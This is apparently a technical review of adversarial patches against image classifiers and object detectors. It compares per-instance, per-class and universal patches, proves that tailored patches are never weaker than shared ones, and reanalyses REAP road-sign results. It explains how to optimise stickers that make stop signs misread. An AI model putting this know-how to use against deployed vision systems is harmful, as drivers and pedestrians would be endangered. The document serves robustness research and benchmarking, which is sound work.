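# Per-class versus per-instance adversarial patches: generation cost, universality and attack success

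## What an adversarial patch is and how widely one can be shared

An adversarial patch is a pattern, confined to one region of an image or object, that causes a computer vision model to make mistakes. An attacker can print it as a sticker or paste it into a digital image. The patch doesn't have to look like what it covers, so the attacker can search for the pixel values that mislead the model most. On a stop sign, such a sticker might cause a car's camera system to miss the sign or read it as a speed limit. The attacker can design a sticker for one sign in one photograph, for every stop sign, or for any scene. An attacker who designs a patch for wider use has fewer patterns to make, but each one has to work in more situations.

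### Placing a patch and searching for one

Let x be a photograph of a stop sign, stored as an array of pixel values between 0 and 1. Let p be the patch, and let m be a mask of the same size as the photograph, equal to 1 where the sticker goes and 0 everywhere else. The patched photograph is

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·p

where the multiplication runs pixel by pixel. Suppose a pixel on the sign has the value 0.8 and the patch has the value 0.1 at that spot. Under the sticker the formula gives 0.1, and nothing of the sign remains. Beside the sticker the pixel keeps its 0.8. A real sticker also looks slanted from the side and dark at dusk, which is why Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, a benchmark of patched road signs, warp and relight the patch to suit each sign before pasting it in.

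To find p, the attacker needs a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from some chosen output. Because the formula consists of sums and products, the attacker can compute the gradient, which is how the loss would change with each pixel of the patch. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, give the procedure in its simplest form. They start from a blank patch and run the patched image through the model. They then shift every patch pixel a little in the direction that raises the score of the wrong label they want and lowers the score of the label the model currently ranks first. They repeat this until the model gives the wanted label with enough confidence. With a stop sign, the wanted label might be "Speed Limit 45". An attacker who would settle for any mistake can just lower the score for "stop sign".

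Much of the research on fooling vision models studies faint noise rather than patches. The noise δ is added to the image, x' = x + δ, and changes every pixel by at most a small amount ε. *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification* (Żołna, Zając and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes attacks that slightly modify most of the image from those that visibly cover part of it. A patch covers few pixels but can change them by any amount. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) points out two practical problems with using faint noise on a road sign: a camera may not register such small changes, and an attacker cannot repaint the background behind the sign. Results about faint noise therefore only suggest how patches might behave.

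### What the model reports and how to count its mistakes

A classifier gives one label to a whole image, such as a photograph cropped to a sign. A detector draws a box around each object it finds in an image, such as a full street scene, and gives each box a label and a confidence score.

Detectors were harder to fool at first, as *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported. In *DPatch*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) found that an early patch designed to make classifiers report a toaster didn't affect the detector Faster R-CNN. They attributed this to Faster R-CNN proposing about 20,000 regions for labelling, far more than a patch built to change a single label can influence. They overcame this by optimising a patch against the boxes and labels together.

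Attacks also differ in the attacker's access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's internals and can compute gradients directly, while a black-box attacker sees only outputs and must either send many queries or build the patch on another model and hope it transfers. Papers use these terms inconsistently. Liu and colleagues call their attack black-box because a patch trained on one detector also fools another, but *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) lists the same attack as white-box because its training relies on gradients.

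The usual measure of success is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of objects the model recognises without the patch that it misses or mislabels with the patch on. If a detector recognises 80 of 100 photographed stop signs without patches, and fails on 20 of those 80 with patches on, the ASR is 20/80, or 25%. The other 20 signs do not count because the detector missed them even without a patch. Including them would overstate the patch's effect by raising the figure to 40 out of 100 (assuming the patch made none of them recognisable).

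Some papers define success more strictly. Eykholt and colleagues count only signs that are misread as the specific wrong label they were aiming for, so a stop sign misread as "Yield" counts as a failed attack even though that error could still be dangerous. Percentages from different papers may therefore need adjusting before they can be compared.

For detectors, a second difficulty is that the ASR depends on how confident the model must be, and how closely its box must fit, for a detection to count. Mean average precision (mAP) avoids choosing a single threshold by averaging a detector's accuracy over classes and thresholds. A stronger attack gives a lower mAP. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a 20-by-20-pixel patch in the corner of each image lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 75.10% to 0.98%.

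### Four levels of sharing

The attacker chooses the patch p that makes the average loss over a collection of images as favourable to the attacker as possible. The search takes this form however widely the patch is to be used, but the collection of images differs.

| Level | Name of the patch | With a stop sign | What the patch has to work on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | per-instance, or tailored | the sign in one photograph | that photograph |
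| One physical object | object-specific | the sign at one junction | every view a camera may have of that sign |
| One class | per-class | any stop sign | all stop signs, each in many views |
| Every image | universal | any scene, with or without a stop sign | all images |

An instance is one object as it appears in one image, so two photographs of the same stop sign contain two instances. Per-class and universal patches are both shared patches.

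Patches made for one image can be extremely brittle. Karmon and colleagues made squares of noise, each for a single photograph and a fixed position. When they moved a square by one pixel, the model went back to the correct label with high confidence. Moving the noise to another photograph also failed, unless they copied a border of the original picture with it. Researchers still develop attacks that work on one image at a time. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, from June 2026, presents an attack that makes a new patch for each image and adapts its size, with a median area of 8.3%.

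A sticker on a real sign has to work from more than one view. The standard method for this is expectation over transformation (EoT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). At every gradient step, the attacker draws random rotations, distances and lighting conditions and optimises the average result across them. Athalye and colleagues used EoT to colour a 3D-printed turtle, and a classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from varied viewpoints. In general, a wider range of views required a larger change to the object.

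Eykholt and colleagues applied the same idea to a stop sign, using real photographs as well as simulated changes of view. They put black and white stickers on a real sign and photographed it at 15 combinations of distance and angle. The classifier labeled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in every photograph and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from video shot from a moving car. These rates are high, but the classifier received images already cropped to the sign. A detector would have had to find the sign in the street.

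To make a per-class patch, the attacker uses photographs of many stop signs instead of just one. The resulting sticker can go on signs the attacker has never seen. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a method of this shared type, which places one patch at the centre of every object found in the training images and optimises it against two detectors at once.

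A universal patch does not even require a stop sign in the scene. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) made ten such patches, optimising each on only 20 images from different classes and against three classifiers together. They then applied the patches to 5,000 other images.

Which level an attacker can use depends partly on what the attacker knows beforehand. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, make this link explicit for medical images. An attacker with an exact copy of a tissue image can tailor the attack to it. One who knows only the diagnosis can use a pattern made for that class, and one who knows neither needs a universal pattern. Their results, on models that were about 97% accurate before the attack, show how differently the levels behave on old and new images:

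| Pattern | Accuracy left on the images used to make it | Accuracy left on unseen images |
|---|---|---|
| One per image | 0.00% | 95.00% |
| One per class | 1.42% | 29.80% (same class) |
| Universal | 14.10% | 12.27% |

On the images used in the optimisation, the tailored patterns did the most damage. On new images they did almost none. It would be a mistake, though, to read the last row as proof that universal patterns beat per-class ones on unseen images, because Wang and colleagues optimised the universal pattern with a different loss. They also worked with faint noise over the whole image, not with patches. (Pathologists use the word "patch" for a small tile of a tissue scan, so a "patch-specific" attack in their paper is an attack on one tile.)

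### A chosen label and a chosen victim

"Targeted" has two independent meanings in this literature. In *Wild Patterns*, a survey of attacks on machine learning, Biggio and Roli (2017) call them error specificity (whether the attacker wants one particular wrong answer) and attack specificity (whether the attacker wants to hit one particular victim). They reserve "targeted" for the second and warn that other authors use it for the first, as most papers on patches do. The clearest usage is "targeted attack" when the attacker has chosen which wrong label to cause, and "targeted adversary" when the attacker has chosen the object or place.

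An attack is targeted if the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model gives, whether or not they have a particular victim in mind. Someone who hands out stickers that make any stop sign read as "Speed Limit 45" is running a targeted attack without having picked a victim. If someone wants cars to overlook the stop sign at one junction and any error will do, they have picked a victim but their attack is untargeted. Only the choice of victim affects whether a tailored patch is worth making. A high success rate for a "targeted patch" may well describe a patch meant to work on any object.

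The class of object a patch is placed on is easily confused with the class that a targeted patch makes the model predict. "Per-class" refers to the first, so a per-class patch for stop signs goes on stop signs, whatever the model then predicts. The ten patches of Pintor and colleagues are universal rather than per-class, because they go on images of any kind. Their names, such as "banana" and "cup", are the labels they are meant to produce.

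A shared patch's success rate depends on both the target class and the class of the image it is placed on. Karmon and colleagues tested shared patches on many kinds of image and reported results for 14 target classes. Their "baseball" patch succeeded on 98% of banana images but only 50% of hatchet images, while their "volcano" patch succeeded on only 6% of the same banana images. An average over classes can hide much of this variation.

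### The first patches and the question of size

Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced the universal patch in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). They optimised a single pattern over random images, positions, sizes and rotations, so that an attacker could download and print someone else's pattern and use it without knowing the scene. In their demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a tabletop "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed the printed sticker on the table, the classifier's label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

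Brown and colleagues also noted that the universal patch had to be "significantly larger" than one made for a single image and a single position. For comparison, they cited earlier work in which changing one pixel of a tiny image, 0.1% of its area, was usually enough to cause an error. This is the earliest sign in the patch literature that a shared patch needs to be larger, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the extra size is due to sharing. Their universal patch had to produce a chosen label on a model they had no access to, whereas the one-pixel attack used full access to its model and counted any error as a success. Either difference alone would call for a larger patch.

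*LaVAN*, published soon afterwards, offers a closer comparison, since both kinds of noise covered about 2% of the image and the attackers had white-box access throughout. Noise made for one image and position produced the chosen label with at least 90% confidence in three quarters of trials or slightly more. Shared noise, optimised over 100 images and tested on 100 others, did so in 43%. The gap nearly disappeared when the label only had to rank first, with success rates of 91% for single-image noise and 89% for shared noise. The trials did not use the same images and labels, and all these figures are for noise with pixel values beyond what a printer or screen can show.

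## Why a shared patch is weaker

An attacker who can make a separate patch for every stop sign can also put the best shared patch on all of them. Separate patches therefore never do worse than a shared one, as long as the attacker finds the best patch each time. This holds for any model and any set of signs, but how much sharing a patch weakens the attack depends on how similar the signs' weak spots are.

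### The inequality and its proof

Let x₁, …, xₙ be photographs of stop signs. Let ℓ(p, x) be the model's loss on photograph x with patch p on the sign, measured so that a higher loss is better for the attacker. The attacker picks p from a fixed set of allowed patches, such as all printable squares of a certain size. Then

max_p (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(p, xᵢ) ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ max_p ℓ(p, xᵢ)

The left side is the average loss when the attacker picks one patch for all the photographs, and the right side is the average loss when the attacker picks the best patch for each photograph.

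To prove the inequality, let p* be the best shared patch. On any photograph xᵢ, the loss ℓ(p*, xᵢ) is at most max_p ℓ(p, xᵢ), because p* is one of the patches the maximum ranges over. Averaging both sides over the n photographs gives the result. The two sides are equal only if a single patch attains the maximum loss on every photograph.

If ℓ is 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right, the averages are attack success rates. Mean average precision pools detections from all images, so it is not an average over objects. But the attacker can match any result of a shared patch by using that patch for all n objects, so the best tailored attack is at least as strong on that measure too.

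Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, prove the result for faint noise, in terms of three risks. The expected risk is the average loss on unaltered images. The universal adversarial risk is the highest average loss that one shared perturbation can cause, and the adversarial risk is the average loss when every image gets its own worst perturbation. They show that

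expected risk ≤ universal adversarial risk ≤ adversarial risk

The left-hand inequality holds because the attacker can choose to add no noise. It need not hold for patches, because a patch always hides something and could even help the model by hiding a confusing smudge. The right-hand inequality does hold for patches, provided that the shared and tailored patches come from the same allowed set. It doesn't apply when a large shared patch is compared with small tailored ones.

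Xu and Singh (2024) describe the same problem geometrically in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*. Each image has its own set of patterns that fool the model. A shared pattern works on several images only if it lies where their sets overlap.

### Three signs and three patches

Suppose an attacker has three stop signs and only three patches to choose from. The table shows which patch fools the model on which sign.

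| | Sign 1 | Sign 2 | Sign 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | yes | yes | no |
| Patch B | no | yes | yes |
| Patch C | yes | no | yes |

An attacker who uses a suitable patch for each sign fools the model on all three, a success rate of 100%. A single shared patch can fool it on at most two, or 67%, because each pair of signs has a patch that works on both, but no patch works on all three.

Using patch A on signs 1 and 2 and patch B on sign 3 brings the success rate back to 100%. The attacker needs fewer patches than signs, but has to know which patch goes on which sign. The 67% is an average across the three signs, so an attacker who cares about sign 3 and has only patch A will fail completely.

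Mummadi and colleagues extend the inequality to such in-between cases. They divide a batch of images into groups and find one perturbation for each group. Writing R(s) for the average loss when groups of s images each share their best perturbation, they get

R(1) ≥ R(2) ≥ R(4) ≥ … ≥ universal adversarial risk

where R(1) is the adversarial risk. The proof repeats the earlier argument. A group of four consists of two pairs, and both pairs could use the perturbation made for the four. Finding the best one for each pair can only raise the loss. The universal perturbation comes last because it has to suit all images, not just one batch.

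The chain holds only if the perturbations are close to optimal and each larger group is a union of smaller ones. Without the second condition, fewer patches can fool the model on more inputs. For example, among six signs, one patch might work only on signs 1, 3 and 5 and another only on signs 2, 4 and 6. An attacker who pairs the signs as 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 then makes three patches and fools the model on half the signs, while one who groups the odd and the even signs makes two patches and fools it on all six.

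### Signs, views and single frames

A physical sign adds another level, because a passing camera records it from many views. Let s stand for a sign and v for a view. Applying the inequality twice gives

max_p mean_s mean_v ℓ ≤ mean_s max_p mean_v ℓ ≤ mean_s mean_v max_p ℓ

The left-hand value is for one patch shared by the whole class, the middle value is for an object-specific patch for each sign, and the right-hand value is for a new patch in every frame. The left-hand step follows from applying the original inequality to the signs, with each sign's loss defined as its average over views. The right-hand step follows from applying the inequality to the views of each sign and then averaging over the signs.

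Suppose two signs are each seen by day and by night. Patch A works on sign 1 at both times, patch B works only on sign 2 by day, and patch C works only on sign 2 by night.

| What the attacker makes | Best choice | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One patch for the class | A on both signs | 2 of 4 frames, 50% |
| One patch per sign | A on sign 1, B or C on sign 2 | 3 of 4 frames, 75% |
| One patch per frame | A, A, B, C | 4 of 4 frames, 100% |

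Half of the 50-point gap comes from sharing a patch across signs and half from sharing it across views. A paper sticker can't change between frames, so tailoring it to one sign can recover only the 25 points lost by sharing across signs. Comparing a class patch with patches made for single photographs measures the whole gap, so it can overstate how much tailoring would help on a real street.

### Conflicting changes to the same pixels

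A shared patch is weaker when different signs need different patches. Suppose that brightening a certain patch pixel raises the loss on sign 1 at a rate of 0.4 and lowers it on sign 2 at a rate of 0.3. That pixel should then be brighter in a patch for sign 1 and darker in a patch for sign 2. The shared patch follows the average rate, 0.05, which favours brightening only weakly and still harms the attack on sign 2. Mummadi and colleagues describe this as "competition" between images for a perturbation of limited capacity.

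Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, measured how attack success changes as more images share a pattern. They randomly divided 10,000 test images into groups, made one faint noise pattern for each group, and tested it on that group's images, so the drop in the table doesn't come from moving to new images. The digits are handwritten numerals from MNIST, and the photographs are small pictures from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

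| Images sharing a pattern | LeNet, digits | GoogLeNet, photographs | VGG16, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.78% | 85.02% | 90.76% |
| 4 | 62.12% | 75.20% | 89.36% |
| 5 | 51.84% | 71.82% | 88.74% |
| 10 | 30.29% | 59.01% | 85.86% |

Sharing a patch across ten images instead of two lowered attack success by 64 points on LeNet but only 5 on VGG16. Both results are consistent with the inequality, which only rules out an increase. The size of the drop has to be measured for each model and kind of image.

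Such differences may arise partly from how far the images share weak spots. Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-Wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, collected tailored noise patterns for MNIST digits and found that a few basic patterns accounted for most of them. Random mixtures of the five main ones fooled an ordinary model on 36% of images, compared with 8–10% for plain random noise. Mixtures made in the same way fooled an adversarially trained model on only 1.7%. The tailored patterns for that model had much less in common, which suggests that sharing a pattern across images weakens an attack more when the model is adversarially trained.

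Images also differ in which wrong label is easiest to reach. A tailored attack can push one stop sign towards "Yield" and another towards "Speed Limit 45". Gupta and colleagues began with a tailored attack that pushed each image towards its nearest wrong label, then changed it to push away from the correct label towards the average of all the others. Its success rate fell from 97.47% to 81.45% on MNIST and from 97.45% to 83.89% on CIFAR-10, but only from 99.43% to 96.23% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A shared patch has this disadvantage only when the attacker will accept any wrong label. If the attacker wants a particular label, tailored patches must be aimed at it too.

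### A few confident errors or many narrow ones

A shared patch is weaker partly because of the loss the attacker maximises. This is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct label. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the attacker can keep raising it by making an existing error more confident. A patch that fools the model very confidently on one sign can therefore have a higher total loss than a patch that fools it on two.

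| | Probability of "stop sign", sign 1 | Probability of "stop sign", sign 2 | Signs misread | Average loss | Average loss, capped at 1.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch X | 0.1% | 90% | 1 | 3.51 | 0.86 |
| Patch Y | 20% | 20% | 2 | 1.61 | 1.61 |

Patch Y causes twice as many errors, but X has the higher uncapped loss because of its extreme result on sign 1. Mummadi and colleagues call this a "winner-takes-all tendency". They correct it by capping each image's loss at −log 0.2, or about 1.61, so that the attacker gains nothing by pushing the correct label's probability below 20%. With the cap, Y scores higher. A tailored patch doesn't have this problem because it is optimised for only one sign.

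Wang, Zhang and colleagues instead give more weight to the images on which a pattern works worst. They measured the share of patterns that fooled the model on every image in their group. With groups of five on GoogLeNet, this share rose from 19.60% to 33.70%, while average success barely changed. With groups of ten, it rose from 0.40% to 2.40%, but average success dropped from 59.01% to 45.46%. An attacker who wants as many errors as possible would therefore do better with the plain average for groups of ten.

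Very low success rates for whole groups are to be expected even when a pattern works on most single images. If a pattern succeeds on each of ten images independently with probability 59.01%, it succeeds on all ten about 0.5% of the time, close to the measured 0.40%. The fall in average success rate is better evidence of how much sharing weakens a pattern.

Bui, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, address the same waste of effort. At each step, their method shifts weight from images that already fool the model to those that don't, while trying to keep the successes. Better objectives of this kind can bring a shared patch closer to the best shared patch, but they can't lift it above the limit that the inequality sets.

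### Adding features and erasing them

An attacker who knows the image can also remove evidence from it. Suppose the brightness in a photograph steps from 0.48 to 0.52 at the edge of a window. Noise that adds 0.02 on the dark side and subtracts 0.02 on the bright side erases the edge. In a photograph with no edge at that spot, the same noise creates a faint one.

Mummadi and colleagues saw this difference in street scenes, using a model that labels every pixel. Noise made for one image weakened existing structure, such as the edges of windowsills, and added structure from the scene they wanted the model to report. Universal noise could only add structure, and its patterns were stronger to compensate. They offer this as a possible explanation and illustrate it with one image, though their experiments on training models against shared noise are consistent with it.

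The explanation applies less strongly to patches. Any patch, shared or tailored, replaces the pixels it covers and leaves the surrounding pixels unchanged. Stop signs have the same layout, so a class patch at a fixed position hides the same letters on every sign. A tailored patch can still exploit its surroundings, for instance by continuing or interrupting a nearby line. That may be why the single-image noise of Karmon and colleagues needed its original border to work on another photograph.

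### What universal noise has in common with real objects

Image models partly rely on "non-robust features", which help to tell classes apart but which small changes can reverse. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) tested how much of this information tailored noise and universal (shared) noise contain.

In one experiment, researchers gave each training image a random new label and added faint noise that made an existing model predict that label. A picture of a dog might be labelled "truck", for example. They then trained a new model on these pictures, in which only the noise connected the image to its label. If the new model could recognise ordinary trucks, the noise must have contained something that real trucks have too.

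After training on tailored noise, the new model labelled 74.5% of ordinary test images correctly. After training on universal noise it managed 23.2%, with ten classes and so a chance level of 10%. Park and colleagues also varied how many images shared a pattern:

| Images sharing a pattern | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model's accuracy on ordinary images | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

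To test whether two images simply split the permitted amount of noise between them, Park and colleagues made tailored noise at half strength. The new model reached 76.6% with this noise, far above the 57.1% for full-strength noise shared by two images. Sharing therefore changes what the pattern contains and doesn't just dilute it.

Restricting a pattern to images of one class barely helped. Accuracy was 23.9% when the images came from a broad class such as dogs, and 27.1% when they came from a narrower one such as terriers. This result is not necessarily discouraging for per-class patches, because the experiment measures what the noise contains, not how often it fools a model, and because photographs of dogs vary much more than photographs of stop signs.

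Park and colleagues found that, at the same strength, tailored noise worked on every training image and universal noise on only some. But universal noise tolerated misplacement better, keeping part of its effect when shifted by more than eight pixels, while tailored noise fell to chance level. For an attacker who can't place a sticker exactly, this could offset some of the success lost by sharing a patch. Tailored noise transferred better to other models for every class they tested.

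### Why a class patch can beat a universal one

The same inequality applies to per-class and universal patches. An attacker who can choose separate patches for stop signs and yield signs could still use the same pattern for both, so the best class patches do at least as well on average as the best universal patch.

In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared a single universal pattern of faint noise with a separate pattern for each class. On CIFAR-10, the single pattern reduced a model's overall accuracy but not its accuracy on "bird". The separate patterns reduced accuracy to around 10% or lower on all ten classes. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on many classes remained high with a single pattern.

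A likely reason is that a universal pattern tends to push images towards one label. Benz and colleagues note that such patterns contain features of a dominant class. Mummadi and colleagues found that an undefended model gave nearly all images the same wrong label under universal noise, even though any wrong label would have counted as a success. If that label is "bird", the pattern can't cause errors on birds. With ten equally common classes, it can succeed on at most 90% of images. A separate pattern for birds can push them towards another label.

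Some classes are harder to attack than others, even when each has its own pattern. Gupta and colleagues computed class patterns for ImageNet directly from a model's weights, without step-by-step search. On VGG-16, the average success rate was 46.00%, but it was below 20% for 77 classes and above 80% for 37. Each class's success rate on ResNet-18 differed from its rate on VGG-16 by only about 11 percentage points on average, so part of the difficulty seems to lie in the classes themselves.

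Benz and colleagues point out that class patterns are impractical if the attacker doesn't know what the next image will show, though someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign does know. It is less clear whether a class patch works on the wrong kind of object. The class patterns of Benz and colleagues still worked very well on other classes, whereas those that Wang and colleagues made for pathology images had little effect outside their own class.

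### Losses that look like the cost of sharing

A shared patch can also perform poorly for reasons unrelated to sharing. The inequality compares the best possible patches on a fixed set of photographs and views, so it covers only part of what an experiment measures.

| Reason for a weak patch | Does the inequality cover it? | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| One pattern has to suit many signs | Yes | Compare shared and tailored patches on the photographs used to make them |
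| Too few training photographs | No | Test the same patch on new photographs |
| Unfamiliar views or lighting | Only for views that were part of the optimisation | Test the patch under the new conditions |
| Too few optimisation steps | No | Continue the search and see whether the patch improves |

The pathology results show how large the second of these losses can be. On the images used to make the patterns, sharing within a class weakened the attack by less than 2 points. Applying the class noise to new images of the same class weakened it by another 28. Most of the weakness on new images therefore came from fitting the training images too closely, although someone who saw only those results could easily blame sharing.

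More training images don't always help. Wang and colleagues found that universal noise made from 900 images worked about as well as noise made from 100,000. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) describes another approach, in which the attacker slightly alters each training image before optimising the shared pattern on it.

Views and lighting need similar care. If the attacker optimises a patch over daylight and dusk, the three-level inequality includes the effectiveness lost by suiting both. It does not cover a failure in rain that the attacker never simulated, which can happen to an object-specific patch as easily as to a class patch.

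The number of optimisation steps can favour either shared or tailored patches. Xu and Singh explain that a shared patch is harder to optimise because the attacker has to consider all the images together, while a tailored attack splits into separate, simpler problems. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), which introduced universal noise, builds a pattern by going through the images one at a time and adding the smallest change that fools the model on the current one. A change for one image can undo the success on another, and the method makes several passes to improve the result. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used 20 steps for every group size, so some of the drop they measured in larger groups may come from stopping the optimisation too early.

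A fixed computing budget puts tailored patches at a disadvantage. With 10,000 search steps for 100 signs, an attacker can use all of them on one shared patch or 100 on each tailored patch. The tailored patches may then be weaker than the shared one, even though better tailored patches exist. The attacker can avoid this by starting each tailored search from the finished shared patch and keeping only changes that improve the result on that sign. If a shared patch beats tailored ones on the same photographs, with the same allowed patches and the same measure of success, the search has missed better tailored patches.

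## How large the gap is on road signs

Hingun and colleagues measured the gap most directly, by testing shared and tailored patches on real road signs. Against two detectors trained to resist patches, a separate patch for each sign succeeded about 11 percentage points more often than one patch per class. Against a third, the difference was less than 3 points. In an earlier version of their paper, they compared the two kinds of patch on an ordinary detector and found a gap of 10.5 points. In every case the two kinds of attack ran under different conditions, so none of these figures isolates the effect of sharing a patch.

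### How REAP puts a patch on a real sign

Earlier researchers mostly either stuck printed patches on a few real signs, which is realistic but gives too few results for statistics, or pasted patches into digital images and ignored the lighting and viewing angle. REAP combines real photographs with simulated patches. Hingun and colleagues annotated 14,651 signs in 8,433 street scenes from Mapillary Vistas, a collection of 20,000 images from around the world. Each sign has its own perspective transformation and lighting transformation.

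To fit the patch to the sign's perspective, a program traces the sign's outline, fits a polygon or an ellipse to it and picks four reference points. It matches these with the same points on a flat, front-on sign to work out how to slant the patch. Triangular signs get a simpler transformation because they have only three corners. The researchers then checked the annotations by eye and corrected errors.

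For the lighting, the program rescales every patch pixel p:

rendered pixel = α·p + β

Here β is the 20th percentile of the pixel values on the photographed sign, and α is the difference between the 80th and the 20th percentile. For example, if the 20th percentile is 0.10 and the 80th is 0.40 on a sign at dusk, α is 0.30. A black patch pixel then appears as 0.10 and a white one as 0.40, so the patch keeps 30% of its contrast. An attacker can compute gradients through both transformations and so optimise a patch for how it will look in the scene.

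Hingun and colleagues checked the rendering against 44 pairs of photographs of 11 signs in four scenes, with and without a printed patch. With the full perspective transformation, the average error in the position of the patch's corners was 1.13, compared with 1.72 when they only moved and scaled the patch. The average error in pixel values was 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated patches therefore look similar to real ones but differ somewhat in brightness.

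The benchmark gives patch sizes in inches, which requires knowing each sign's size. Photographs don't show this, so the researchers assigned one standard size to each class. They treated every stop sign as 36 inches wide, although some are 24 or 48. On a 24-inch sign, a nominal 10-inch patch is only 6.7 inches across.

REAP has two versions. The main one divides the signs into 100 classes and gives the attacker five images per class to make a patch. The simpler one, REAP-S, groups signs into 11 classes by shape and size, with 50 attack images per class. An octagon is almost always a stop sign, but the "circle" class includes speed limits, no-entry signs and many others. The comparison of shared and tailored patches uses REAP-S.

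### Shared and tailored patches on defended detectors

The researchers trained three detectors to find road signs: Faster R-CNN, the single-pass detector YOLOF, and DINO, a newer transformer-based detector. They also made a defended version of each through adversarial training on patched signs. For each sign, they made a new patch, put it at a random position and improved it with five gradient steps. They started from patches saved in the previous round of training to get more out of so few steps. The resulting patches were tailored to each sign but much weaker than those a full attack would produce.

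They then attacked the defended detectors with 10-by-10-inch patches. For the per-class attack, they optimised one patch on the 50 attack images for each class and tested it on other signs. For the per-instance attack, they optimised a patch on each test sign, using the exact perspective and lighting of that photograph.

| Defended detector | Per-class ASR | Per-instance ASR | Gap in points | Ratio |
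|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.1% | 16.0% | 10.9 | 3.1 |
| YOLOF | 17.7% | 28.2% | 10.5 | 1.6 |
| DINO | 0.1% | 2.7% | 2.6 | 27 |

The gaps in percentage points are nearly equal for Faster R-CNN and YOLOF, but tailoring triples the success rate on one and raises it by about 60% on the other. DINO has the smallest gap in points and by far the largest ratio. That ratio is unreliable because its denominator, 0.1%, is rounded. The true rate could be anywhere between 0.05% and 0.15%, so the ratio could be anywhere between about 18 and 55.

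The mAP figures, where a lower value means a stronger attack, rank the detectors differently:

| Defended detector | No patch | Per-class patch | Per-instance patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 66.0 | 65.7 | 59.3 |
| YOLOF | 58.5 | 51.3 | 46.5 |
| DINO | 65.7 | 75.1 | 63.7 |

By this measure, the gap between shared and tailored patches is 6.4 points on Faster R-CNN, 4.8 on YOLOF and 11.4 on DINO. The shared patch barely affected Faster R-CNN. On DINO, the shared patch raised accuracy 9.4 points above its level with no patch, while the tailored patch lowered it by only 2.0.

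Hingun and colleagues suspect that DINO overfitted to the patches used in its training. A detector trained on patched signs might use a patch as evidence that a sign is there. They write on their conference poster that adversarial training appears very effective against universal attacks but also appears to overfit to the attack.

### Differences between the two attacks

The per-class attack ran for 1,000 steps, which the researchers describe as more than enough to converge. The per-instance attack needed a separate search for every sign, so it ran for only 100 steps, and it still took about a week of GPU time. Its step size was 0.02. If each step changes a pixel by that full amount, going from black to white takes 50 steps, so a pixel can cross that range only twice. A longer search would probably find stronger per-instance patches and widen the gap.

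The success rate of the best possible tailored patches is an upper bound on the success of every kind of attack, by the inequality in the previous section. Hingun and colleagues describe the per-instance result as this upper bound, but the bound doesn't hold for the patches found by a 100-step search. The 2.7% on DINO is a lower bound on what tailored patches can do.

The per-instance attack also has an advantage because its patches are tested on the same photographs used to make them, while the per-class patches are tested on new signs. The gap therefore also includes the effectiveness a shared patch loses on new images, which was the larger loss in the pathology experiments of Wang, Yang and colleagues. Testing each REAP-S patch on its own 50 attack images would show whether it is also the larger loss for road signs.

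The YOLOF comparison may mix two attacks. Hingun and colleagues chose *DPatch* with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard optimiser, for most of their experiments, and that attack's per-class ASR on defended YOLOF is 12.7%. The 17.7% in the comparison matches a different attack, the RP2 method of Eykholt and colleagues with the Adam optimiser. Hingun and colleagues may have picked the strongest per-class attack for each detector, since the Faster R-CNN figure is also the highest among the four attacks they tried on it. But if the per-instance patches for YOLOF came from *DPatch* with PGD, the gap under the same attack is 15.5 points instead of 10.5.

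Transfer results are also direct evidence that the search missed better shared patches. A per-class patch made on defended YOLOF succeeded on 7.0% of signs when moved to defended Faster R-CNN, while the patch made on Faster R-CNN itself succeeded on 5.1%. Both patches had the same size and used one pattern per class, so the best shared patch must reach at least 7.0% on these signs. On DINO, a patch made on synthetic signs reached 0.4%, four times the rate of the patch made on DINO itself.

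| Defended detector | Shared patch used for comparison | Shared ASR | Gap to per-instance ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | as published | 5.1% | 10.9 points |
| Faster R-CNN | moved from defended YOLOF | 7.0% | 9.0 points |
| YOLOF | as published | 17.7% | 10.5 points |
| YOLOF | default attack | 12.7% | 15.5 points |
| DINO | as published | 0.1% | 2.6 points |
| DINO | made on synthetic signs | 0.4% | 2.3 points |

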